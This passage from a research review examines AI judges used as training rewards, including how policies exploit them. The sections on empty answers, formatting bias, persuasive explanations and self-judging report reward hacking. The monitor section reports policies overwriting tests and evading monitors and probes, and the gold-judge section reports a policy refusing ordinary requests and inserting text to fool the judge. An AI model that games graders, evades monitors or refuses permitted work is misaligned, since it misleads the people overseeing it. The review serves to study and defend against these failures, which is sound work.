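| First round, no correctness score | 76.03 | 73.34 | 86.96 | 58.64 |
| First round, no completeness score | 80.98 | 72.94 | 87.91 | 55.26 |

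When the judge saw the image but no reference, training lowered both measures of completeness and raised precision. The model became more cautious, though less so than when it was trained on Gemini's overall scores. This happened even though the judge scored completeness separately, which suggests that asking a judge about omissions doesn't help much if it can't find them.

Removing the image did much less harm. Factuality still rose from 76.25 to 81.37 when the judge saw only two captions, one of them a reference from the untrained policy. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing the captions rather than checking them against the image.

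A likely explanation is that a model's true statements are more consistent than its false ones. Suppose the starting model reads the price on the market-stall sign correctly in 70% of its captions, and its wrong readings vary. A caption with the right price agrees with the reference 70% of the time, while a caption with any particular wrong price agrees far less often. Rewarding agreement therefore makes the right price more common. But if the model misreads the price as £3 in 70% of its captions, the same training makes that mistake more common. An accurate judge with access to the image could prevent this.

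The separate scores mostly worked as intended. Without the correctness score, factuality was no better than before training, and without the completeness score, recall was slightly worse. Removing the text-quality score changed the CapMAS average by only 0.14 points.

Precision on DecapBench fell from 87.80 to 86.42 in the second round, although Lu and colleagues write that this round improved every metric. In their Prism evaluation, the first round barely changed the average, from 64.65 to 64.70, and the second raised it to 66.58. The second round's clearest benefit was in factuality.

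They also tested whether training on selected captions would work as well as reinforcement learning. They had the starting model write eight captions per image, then trained a copy of it to imitate the caption with the highest VCap reward. After this single round of selection, the copy's CapMAS average was 77.65, slightly below the starting model's 77.91, while the first round of reinforcement learning reached 81.52. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the captions that the policy samples next, so small improvements can accumulate.

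The results for video are less clear. On VCapsBench, accuracy rose from 63.28 to 71.34 in the first round, but the inconsistency rate also rose, from 11.77 to 14.01, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the captions making more claims. On another benchmark, VDC, the paper gives two averages for the untrained model, 30.78 with the main results and 33.76 with the ablations. The gain from the first round is 4.4 points in the main results and 1.7 in the ablations.

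### What each design needs and can miss

In all four designs below, the judge sees the image. The designs differ in how they direct the judge's attention, which largely determines which errors they can miss.

| Design | What it needs besides the judge | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score (Xing and colleagues) | Nothing | Omissions, and any fault that the judge overlooks or likes |
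| Separate claims (Tang and colleagues) | A model to split captions, and questions to test completeness | False claims outside the five it checks, and omissions that no question covers |
| Differences between captions (*ClaimDiff-RL*) | Reference captions | Errors and omissions that the two captions share |
| Three scores (Lu and colleagues) | Reference captions, which the untrained policy can write | Shared errors and omissions, and invented details that the reference does not contradict |

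ClaimDiff-RL should catch more invented details than VCap, because its judge lists every claim that appears in only one caption and checks it against the image. It also takes more computation, because grading eight captions for each of its 10,000 training images requires 80,000 calls to a large commercial model, and each reply describes each difference separately.

Both designs work best when the reference and the policy's captions have different faults. VCap's references are easy to produce, but they come from the model that most resembles the policy. ClaimDiff-RL uses references from a stronger model, but its policy had already learned to imitate that model's captions. Neither paper's experiments compare references from related and unrelated models, so it is unknown how much this resemblance hurts training.

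## Judges that compare an answer with a reference

A question about an image often has a known answer, so the judge only has to check whether the policy's answer means the same as this reference. It doesn't have to work out the right answer itself or assess a whole description. Suppose the question about the museum chart is how many more people visited in 2024 than in 2023, and the reference is "9,000". A program that compares strings would accept "9,000" but reject "nine thousand" and "9k more visitors". A language model can accept all three, but it may also accept answers that don't match the reference.

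### Comparing answers in VLM training

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two VLMs, describes a reward system of this kind. The policy marks its final answer with special tokens, and the grader compares only the marked text with the reference. For chart questions, a program accepts numerical answers within a set tolerance. It checks text answers for an exact match, and if there isn't one, a language model compares the meanings. The rules differ between tasks because "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a math problem but not to a request to transcribe a label.

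*VTool-R1* (2025) also uses a language model to match free-form answers about charts. The judge in *VisionThink* (2025) works entirely in text and returns 1 or 0. *VisionThink* reports that language models judged more accurately than VLMs and cost less, since they didn't have to process the image. A check of 1,000 cases found no errors.

Such a check covers only the kinds of answer in the sample, and training can produce new kinds. In pilot runs for the GLM models, two appeared after more than 500 training iterations. The policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light", and some judges accepted these answers. This may be because neither answer contradicts a reference such as "7" or "0.99c".

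A weak grader for one task may harm performance on others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In one GLM run, the grader for science and math questions was accurate, but the two graders for other single-image and multi-image questions were not. The policy learned to exploit the multi-image grader. After step 150, the science and math reward stopped rising, and scores on related benchmarks fell sharply. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* attributes this to the multi-image grader, but the grader for other single-image questions was also inaccurate, so the run doesn't isolate the cause.

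Controlled evidence on VLMs is scarcer. Yao and colleagues trained VLMs on deliberately flawed rewards, but most of those rewards used rules and keyword matching. The controlled experiments below used text-only models, trained mostly on math. A judge that sees only text has the same task whether or not the policy saw an image, so its weaknesses should also be present when it is used to train VLMs. However, VLMs may differ from text-only models in how often they write the answers that trigger those weaknesses.

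### Why average accuracy can mislead

Let a be the policy's accuracy, TPR the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate. The expected reward is

$$a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,a$$

If the judge's errors don't depend on how an answer is written, TPR and FPR stay the same throughout training. The average reward then rises linearly with accuracy as long as TPR exceeds FPR. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.44 at 40% accuracy and 0.61 at 60%.

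Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled how GRPO behaves under such errors. In their model, the policy improves if the true positive rate (TPR) is higher than the false positive rate (FPR), drifts if the two are equal, and gets worse if the TPR is lower. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards. As predicted, its accuracy switched between rising and falling at the point where the two rates were equal.

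In the model, a noisier judge only slows learning, but real runs end after a fixed number of steps. For one of these experiments, with TPR − FPR at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 16.0 when most of the judge's errors were rejecting right answers and 14.6 when most were accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards.

For errors of this kind, balanced accuracy is enough to choose a judge. It is the average of the share of right answers accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of wrong answers rejected (one minus the false positive rate, FPR). This equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so the judge with the higher balanced accuracy always gives the stronger signal.

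This argument fails when the judge's errors follow a pattern that the policy can produce. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones, but also accepts the words "Thought process:" 60% of the time. If the policy solves 30% of the problems, real attempts earn an average reward of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.30, while "Thought process:" earns 0.60. The policy can therefore double its reward by always answering with those two words, even though its accuracy falls to zero.

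Testing the judge on the policy's early outputs would barely reveal the problem. If one output in 1,000 consists of those words, the overall false positive rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

Egashira and colleagues built faults like this into an accurate checker for sums of decimal numbers. In one experiment, the checker accepted any output containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python code and make up its result. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the accurate checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy put it before mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

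In a third experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it accepted almost every answer, and the policy stopped getting more precise. Too wide a tolerance for numbers read from a chart could have the same effect.

### Judges that accept empty answers

The faults in those experiments were artificial, but real judges have similar ones. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding them when a training run collapsed. The policy's outputs had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them even though it had the reference.

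They then gave such responses to other judges. These are the acceptance rates on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | ":" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A larger judge is not always safer, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" almost six times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version.

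Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, showed that a more accurate judge can make training worse. They started with rule-based checkers for math answers, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of right ones on average. To recover those, they had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected, which raised the trained policy's average score on six math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

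They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. On a fixed set of answers, the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations with the new judge, the policy began to answer with a single "{" or with gibberish. The training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. The best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6.

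Checking the rules first did not prevent this. The rules correctly rejected "{", which sent it to the judge that accepted it.

The model that Huang and colleagues started from accepted empty symbols on 23.6% of test problems, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning, but the policy never exploited this weakness in the original model. They suggest that their policy was too weak to do so.

### Predicting which loophole a policy exploits first

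Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether exposure, the product of a pattern's propensity (how often the policy writes it) and its false-positive rate, can predict exploitation before training starts. In their runs the policy wrote 256 responses per step, so a pattern initially earns

$$256 \times \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR}$$

rewards per step on average. They expected the policy to exploit the pattern with the highest value first.

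The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the problems were math questions with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty answer, including "{", "Thought process:", fake system messages and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. They measured the false positive rate of each kind by giving it to the judge as the answer to 471 problems.

Without intervention, the policy wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers. The shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. This separates propensity from FPR, which might otherwise rise and fall together.

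Lyu and colleagues then trained the policy with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. A separate rule-based checker tracked which answers were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main experiments, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2.

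They also tested how well each measure separates exploited patterns from the rest, using four of the judges and 24 of the runs. They evaluated each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
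| The judge's average accuracy | 0.379 |

The last figure means that relying on the more accurate judge would have been worse than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, because a judge's average accuracy is the same for all 14 patterns and so can't identify the dangerous ones. FPR alone does well here, since a policy can't gain reward from a pattern that the judge always rejects. Exposure is mainly useful for identifying which of several accepted patterns the policy will exploit first.

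The experiments may also explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. Their fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it came from. When training on hard problems started from the same planted policies, it led to exploitation of the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and of the original model in one, even though the fine-tuned judge had the higher balanced accuracy (0.979 compared with 0.933).

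In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either FPR or propensity predicted the other, and they recorded these predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Rewards per step | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
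| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

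Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs, but it doesn't predict what happens after that. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B, "Thought process:" later replaced "{". Once most responses in a group are "{", the average reward is close to 0.69, so a pattern that the judge accepts 86% of the time earns an above-average reward.

These results come from one small policy, which learned the patterns from planted examples. In the main runs, planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Three runs without planting showed no exploitation. The study is therefore good evidence about which available loophole a policy exploits first, but it provides little evidence about how often a policy finds one unaided. The policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues found theirs unaided. Huang and colleagues used a larger policy, and the exploitation appeared around iteration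 450, after the point where Lyu and colleagues' runs ended.

### Hard problems make exploits more profitable

Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it solved five to seven times in eight. Every case of exploitation occurred on the hard set.

GRPO's advantages help to explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

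$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Suppose the policy answers a hard problem eight times, with seven wrong answers and one "{", and the judge accepts only the "{". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so "{" gets an advantage of 0.875/0.354, or 2.47. Now suppose that on an easy problem the judge accepts five right answers and one "{", and rejects two wrong answers. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so "{" gets an advantage of 0.54.

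The difference was smaller in the actual runs. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would narrow this gap but not close it.

An exploit also has to earn more reward than a real attempt for training to reinforce it. In the earlier example, "Thought process:" earned 0.60 and a real attempt earned 0.30. If the policy could solve 76% of the problems, a real attempt would earn 0.73, and training would move the policy away from the exploit. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

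Developers have a good reason to choose hard problems, because a group of answers to the same problem gives no learning signal if every answer is right. In a pilot run for the GLM models, the policy exceeded 90% accuracy on over half of the prompts after 200 steps. Replacing those prompts with harder ones makes training more efficient, but it also gives the policy more to gain from exploiting any loophole in the judge.

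### A formatting style that misled GPT-4o

A model can also exploit a judge with an answer that isn't empty. In April 2026, Jinyan Su described an accidental case in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su trained four text-only models on four mixtures of tasks, for 16 runs in all. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the reference. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, began to rise from about 5%, eventually reaching about 95%.

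At the end of training, Su checked the model's responses to 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its main words, and found that the model had not learned the answers.

| Model | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after HotpotQA training | 31.3% | 6.7% |

After training, 85% of the responses that GPT-4o judged correct did not contain the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve, but both accuracies are far too high.

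The trained model's answers were longer and full of headings, bullet points, bold text and made-up "Key context" sections. To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's responses without changing the answers. Judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This supports the formatting explanation, though Su doesn't report checking whether GPT-4o added correct facts while reformatting.

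GPT-4o graded the trained model's answers five times, with nearly the same result each time. Its errors were consistent, so averaging several verdicts would not have helped.

This pattern arose without being planted. In the other runs, up to 22% of the answers to HotpotQA questions already had headings, compared with 59% in the exploited run. A style that models use routinely has a far higher propensity than a lone "{", so even a mild bias in the judge can give it a high exposure. The same pattern could arise just as easily in a VLM's answers about images.

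Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which contained many examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt to check only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem did not return in many later runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 15 of the original 16 runs had shown no sign of it either.

### Audits, rules and more robust judges

Developers can measure exposure before training. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensities from 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run, and each judge needed to grade only 471 copies of each pattern. A newer judge isn't necessarily safe. In their audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted hardly any of the patterns.

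The audit covers only patterns that someone thought to include. The 14 patterns in this study would not have revealed the answer "a correct number between 0 and 10". *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* recommends testing each grader on the kinds of answer that its own task produces and revising it after each failure. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, because the outputs change in between.

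A program can also reject known patterns before they reach the judge, but blocking them one at a time achieves little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked, and the policy exploited another pattern in every run. Blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps. A rule that describes what a valid answer looks like should work better. If every reference is a whole number, the grader can reject anything that isn't one, which excludes both "{" and "Thought process:". Free-form answers don't allow such a strict rule.

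Retraining can largely stop a judge from accepting empty answers. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned two judges on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test these judges as a training reward.

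Gupta and Joshi describe a similar remedy from the paper *AdvJudge-Zero*. Fine-tuning a judge on known exploits prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Another option is a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one such judge, xVerify-3B, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They suggest that misleading answers can sway a judge more easily when it writes out its reasoning. The smaller xVerify-0.5B accepted almost none of Lyu and colleagues' patterns, and no policy exploited it.

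### Monitors during training

A second model can watch for exploitation during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B in three text-only settings where exploitation arises without planted examples. They used two kinds of monitor, a language model that read the output and a probe (a small classifier) that read the policy's internal activations.

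In the first setting, the policy could pass a coding task by overwriting the tests. Most runs still ended in exploitation even when training penalised outputs that a monitor flagged. The policy learned to make its cheating look harmless. It added explanations after the code in 5% of exploits without a monitor and in 29% with a language model as the monitor.

The monitor's accuracy before training was again a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy could not learn to exploit random mistakes. Four language models had similar accuracy as monitors before training, but the more capable ones remained more reliable during it.

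Evading one monitor also helped the policy evade others. In runs where the monitor's accuracy fell by 43 points, the accuracy of three language models not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points on the same outputs. A second judge is therefore not a fully independent check.

Easier problems reduced exploitation here too. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set of coding problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set.

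Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors in the other two settings. They used a stronger language model, added easier problems, and set the monitor to flag more outputs, even though this raised more false alarms. In the medical setting, the reward compared the policy's answer with a physician's but gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved language-model monitor cut the rate of this exploit by 23.2 percentage points, to the rate of a policy trained without the loophole, and did not reduce performance.

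The third setting rewarded short biographies for detail, accuracy and quality, which led the policy to invent facts, much as a captioner can invent objects. The original language-model monitor made no difference, but the improved one reduced the exploit by 86.2 points. An improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

In the coding setting, penalties that were too light had no effect, but with the heaviest ones, the policy ended up giving only wrong answers to evade the probe in 40% of the runs that used one. Discarding flagged outputs instead of penalising them stopped the policy from changing its activations to evade the probe, though it could still exploit mistakes the probe already made. Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

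## Judges that have no reference answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has to determine whether the policy's answer is right. Suppose the policy is given a bar chart of museum visitors and has to calculate how many more people visited in 2024 than in 2023. It misreads the bar for 2023 and writes, "There were 18,000 visitors in 2024 and 12,000 in 2023, so 6,000 more." The subtraction is correct and the explanation is easy to follow. A judge that reads the chart carefully will get a difference of 9,000 and reject the answer, but one that only checks whether the response makes sense will accept it.

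If the judge often accepts wrong answers that sound convincing, training rewards whatever makes a response convincing. Correct answers tend to be convincing, so the reward can still improve the policy. But on questions the policy can't solve, it can raise its reward only by making its wrong answers more convincing. These answers are harder to filter out than the empty ones that some judges accept even with a reference, because they look like ordinary correct answers.

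### How explanations sway VLM judges

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 14 VLMs. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied the explanations for the answers without changing the answers.

| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
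|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

Explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If these verdicts were used as a training reward, adding a plain justification would raise the average reward by 0.127 for a wrong answer and 0.107 for a right one, so training would favour adding one in either case. A wrong answer with a justification would receive almost as much reward as a right answer without one.

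An explanation makes the judges more lenient only if it supports the answer. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 much stricter. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, so this weakness varies among VLMs.

A judge can be misled even when it can answer the question itself. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered an average of 93.2% correctly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came with no explanation, but only 77% of those that came with a persuasive one.

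Cai and colleagues didn't train a policy, and all but one of the training experiments in the rest of this section use text-only policies. The text-only results carry over to VLMs if two conditions hold. The first is that VLM judges accept plausible wrong answers, which these tests show they do. The second is that VLM policies write such answers often enough for training to reinforce the most convincing ones. They probably do, since VLMs can misread an image and then reason fluently from the mistake, but the text-only experiments can't confirm it.

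The exception is Yao and colleagues, who trained VLMs, but their experiments only partly fill this gap. On safety questions, adding a keyword check for visual evidence to the reward raised the share of hacked outputs from 25.5% to 27.7% for a 2-billion-parameter policy, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous questions. On chart questions, using a VLM to judge whether the answer was grounded in the image reduced hacking. However, both rewards also compared the answer with a reference, and the judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which they also used as their trusted evaluator on the safety questions.

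### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a text-only model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgments of grade-school math problems. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model graded each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. The training algorithm paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and made the accepted ones more likely. (The algorithm was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs instead of from GRPO's group averages.)

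Zhou also compared every final answer with an answer key that neither the judge nor the training algorithm used. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the policy's true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The accuracy was this low because Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format without extended reasoning. This was deliberate, because the possible gap between judged and true accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, the gap is

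$$(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

The gap can't exceed 1 − a because FPR can't exceed 1. At 20.9% accuracy, the limit is 79.1 points, and the observed gap was 73.5 points. When the policy could reason normally, its accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was about 9 to 13 points. The 73.5-point gap therefore shows the risk on tasks that the policy usually fails, but it isn't an estimate of the gap in a typical training run.

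A control run supports the conclusion that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points. Zhou also had the original, frozen judge grade answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers, which affects some caption judges, doesn't explain the increase.

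Judges that were not used in training also accepted the new errors more often than earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B went from accepting 48% of wrong answers to 57%, Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%, and the larger Qwen3-14B from 57% to 77%. Requiring the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges to agree helped somewhat, but they still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs.

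Training on the unanimous verdict of three judges raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the three, rose from 56% to 85%. Different judges seem to accept the same kinds of mistake, so a policy that learns to produce answers several judges accept also becomes better at producing answers that others accept.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy did not improve. The rate did not rise in the other two runs, so the same set-up does not always lead to hacking.

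### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve each problem before grading helped little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

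Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. If the judge solves 93% of the problems and works independently of the policy's answer, it accepts at most 7% of wrong answers. In practice it accepts fewer, because two wrong answers often differ.

Zhou attributes the improvement to stopping the policy's answer from influencing the judge. But the ordinary judge was also limited to 256 tokens per reply, and the required format listed the score before the explanation. Some of the improvement may come from making the judge do the calculation.

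When a judge solves the task before grading, its own answer serves as the reference, so the judge must be able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems. Each judge chose among 16 candidate programs, and Zhou measured how far the judge's acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

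Zhou also trained Qwen3-4B with a version of this reward in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the reward prevented hacking, but the policy's math accuracy stayed about the same.

The benefit was much smaller when Cai and colleagues asked VLM judges to answer first. Rejections of wrong answers rose by 13% compared with judging with a persuasive explanation alone, and the effect varied between judges. The 14 judges answered only 52% of the main set of questions correctly, so their own answers were often unreliable references.

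Zhou's method also needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, which a caption doesn't have. *MJ1* (2026) presents a multimodal judge that uses a similar order for open-ended responses. The judge describes the images before it extracts and checks the response's claims. This could keep a caption from influencing how the judge reads the image, but it would not correct a judge that misreads the image on its own.

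### A stronger model as the gold check

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no answer key, so developers might train on a small judge's grades and check the results with a stronger "gold-standard" judge, which they trust more and keep out of the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with about 120 billion parameters.

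The gold judge graded about 164,000 responses to a wide range of requests, on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used these grades to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some learned to give a grade immediately. Others learned to reason before grading, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to the gold judge's.

They then trained three text-only policies with GRPO, using the small judges' grades as the reward, and had the gold judge grade their responses to 1,000 new requests. With judges that didn't reason, the policies eventually received nearly perfect grades from the judges they trained on, but the gold judge's grades rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither a 14-billion-parameter judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

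Training with judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning succeeded according to the gold judge. Its grades kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

But in more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused ordinary requests, invented reasons for refusing and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter the trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

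The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another model, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of responses. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), and 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well there, so the starting model matters too.

The small judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set didn't predict what happened in training. In the table, perfect agreement would be 100.

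| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's grades for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given grading criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Became very high |

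A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also acquires its weaknesses. The policy can then find those weaknesses by training on the copy's grades, without ever receiving a grade from the gold judge. This would explain why the gold check failed here, but not why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, since it had no role in training the judges. Different models appear to share some weaknesses, as in Zhou's experiments.

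A stronger model's approval is therefore not a safe gold check, even when that model is far more capable than the policy. People reading a sample of the outputs would have noticed the refusals immediately. The danger is greatest when the reward model was trained on output from the model used for checking. This would happen if a captioner's developers trained a small VLM judge on a large VLM's grades and then used the large VLM to measure progress.

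### Rubrics that reward what an answer includes

A list of specific criteria, called a rubric, gives the judge less to decide at once. For each criterion, the judge only has to decide whether the response meets it. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a user asks when to see a doctor about a sprained ankle. The rubric gives 5 points for mentioning an inability to put weight on the foot, 3 for mentioning numbness and 2 for recommending ice. A response that covers weight and ice but not numbness scores 0.7. Adding the false claim that every sprain needs surgery does not lower the score, because no criterion penalizes it.

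*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-praise and long-windedness as typical ways to exploit rubric-based rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) try to separate hacking caused by judges that misapply a rubric from hacking caused by rubrics that leave something out.

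Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The weaker judge was GPT-4o-mini and the stronger was gpt-oss-120b. At regular checkpoints, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated what share of the newly credited criteria, by weight, all three rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
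|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

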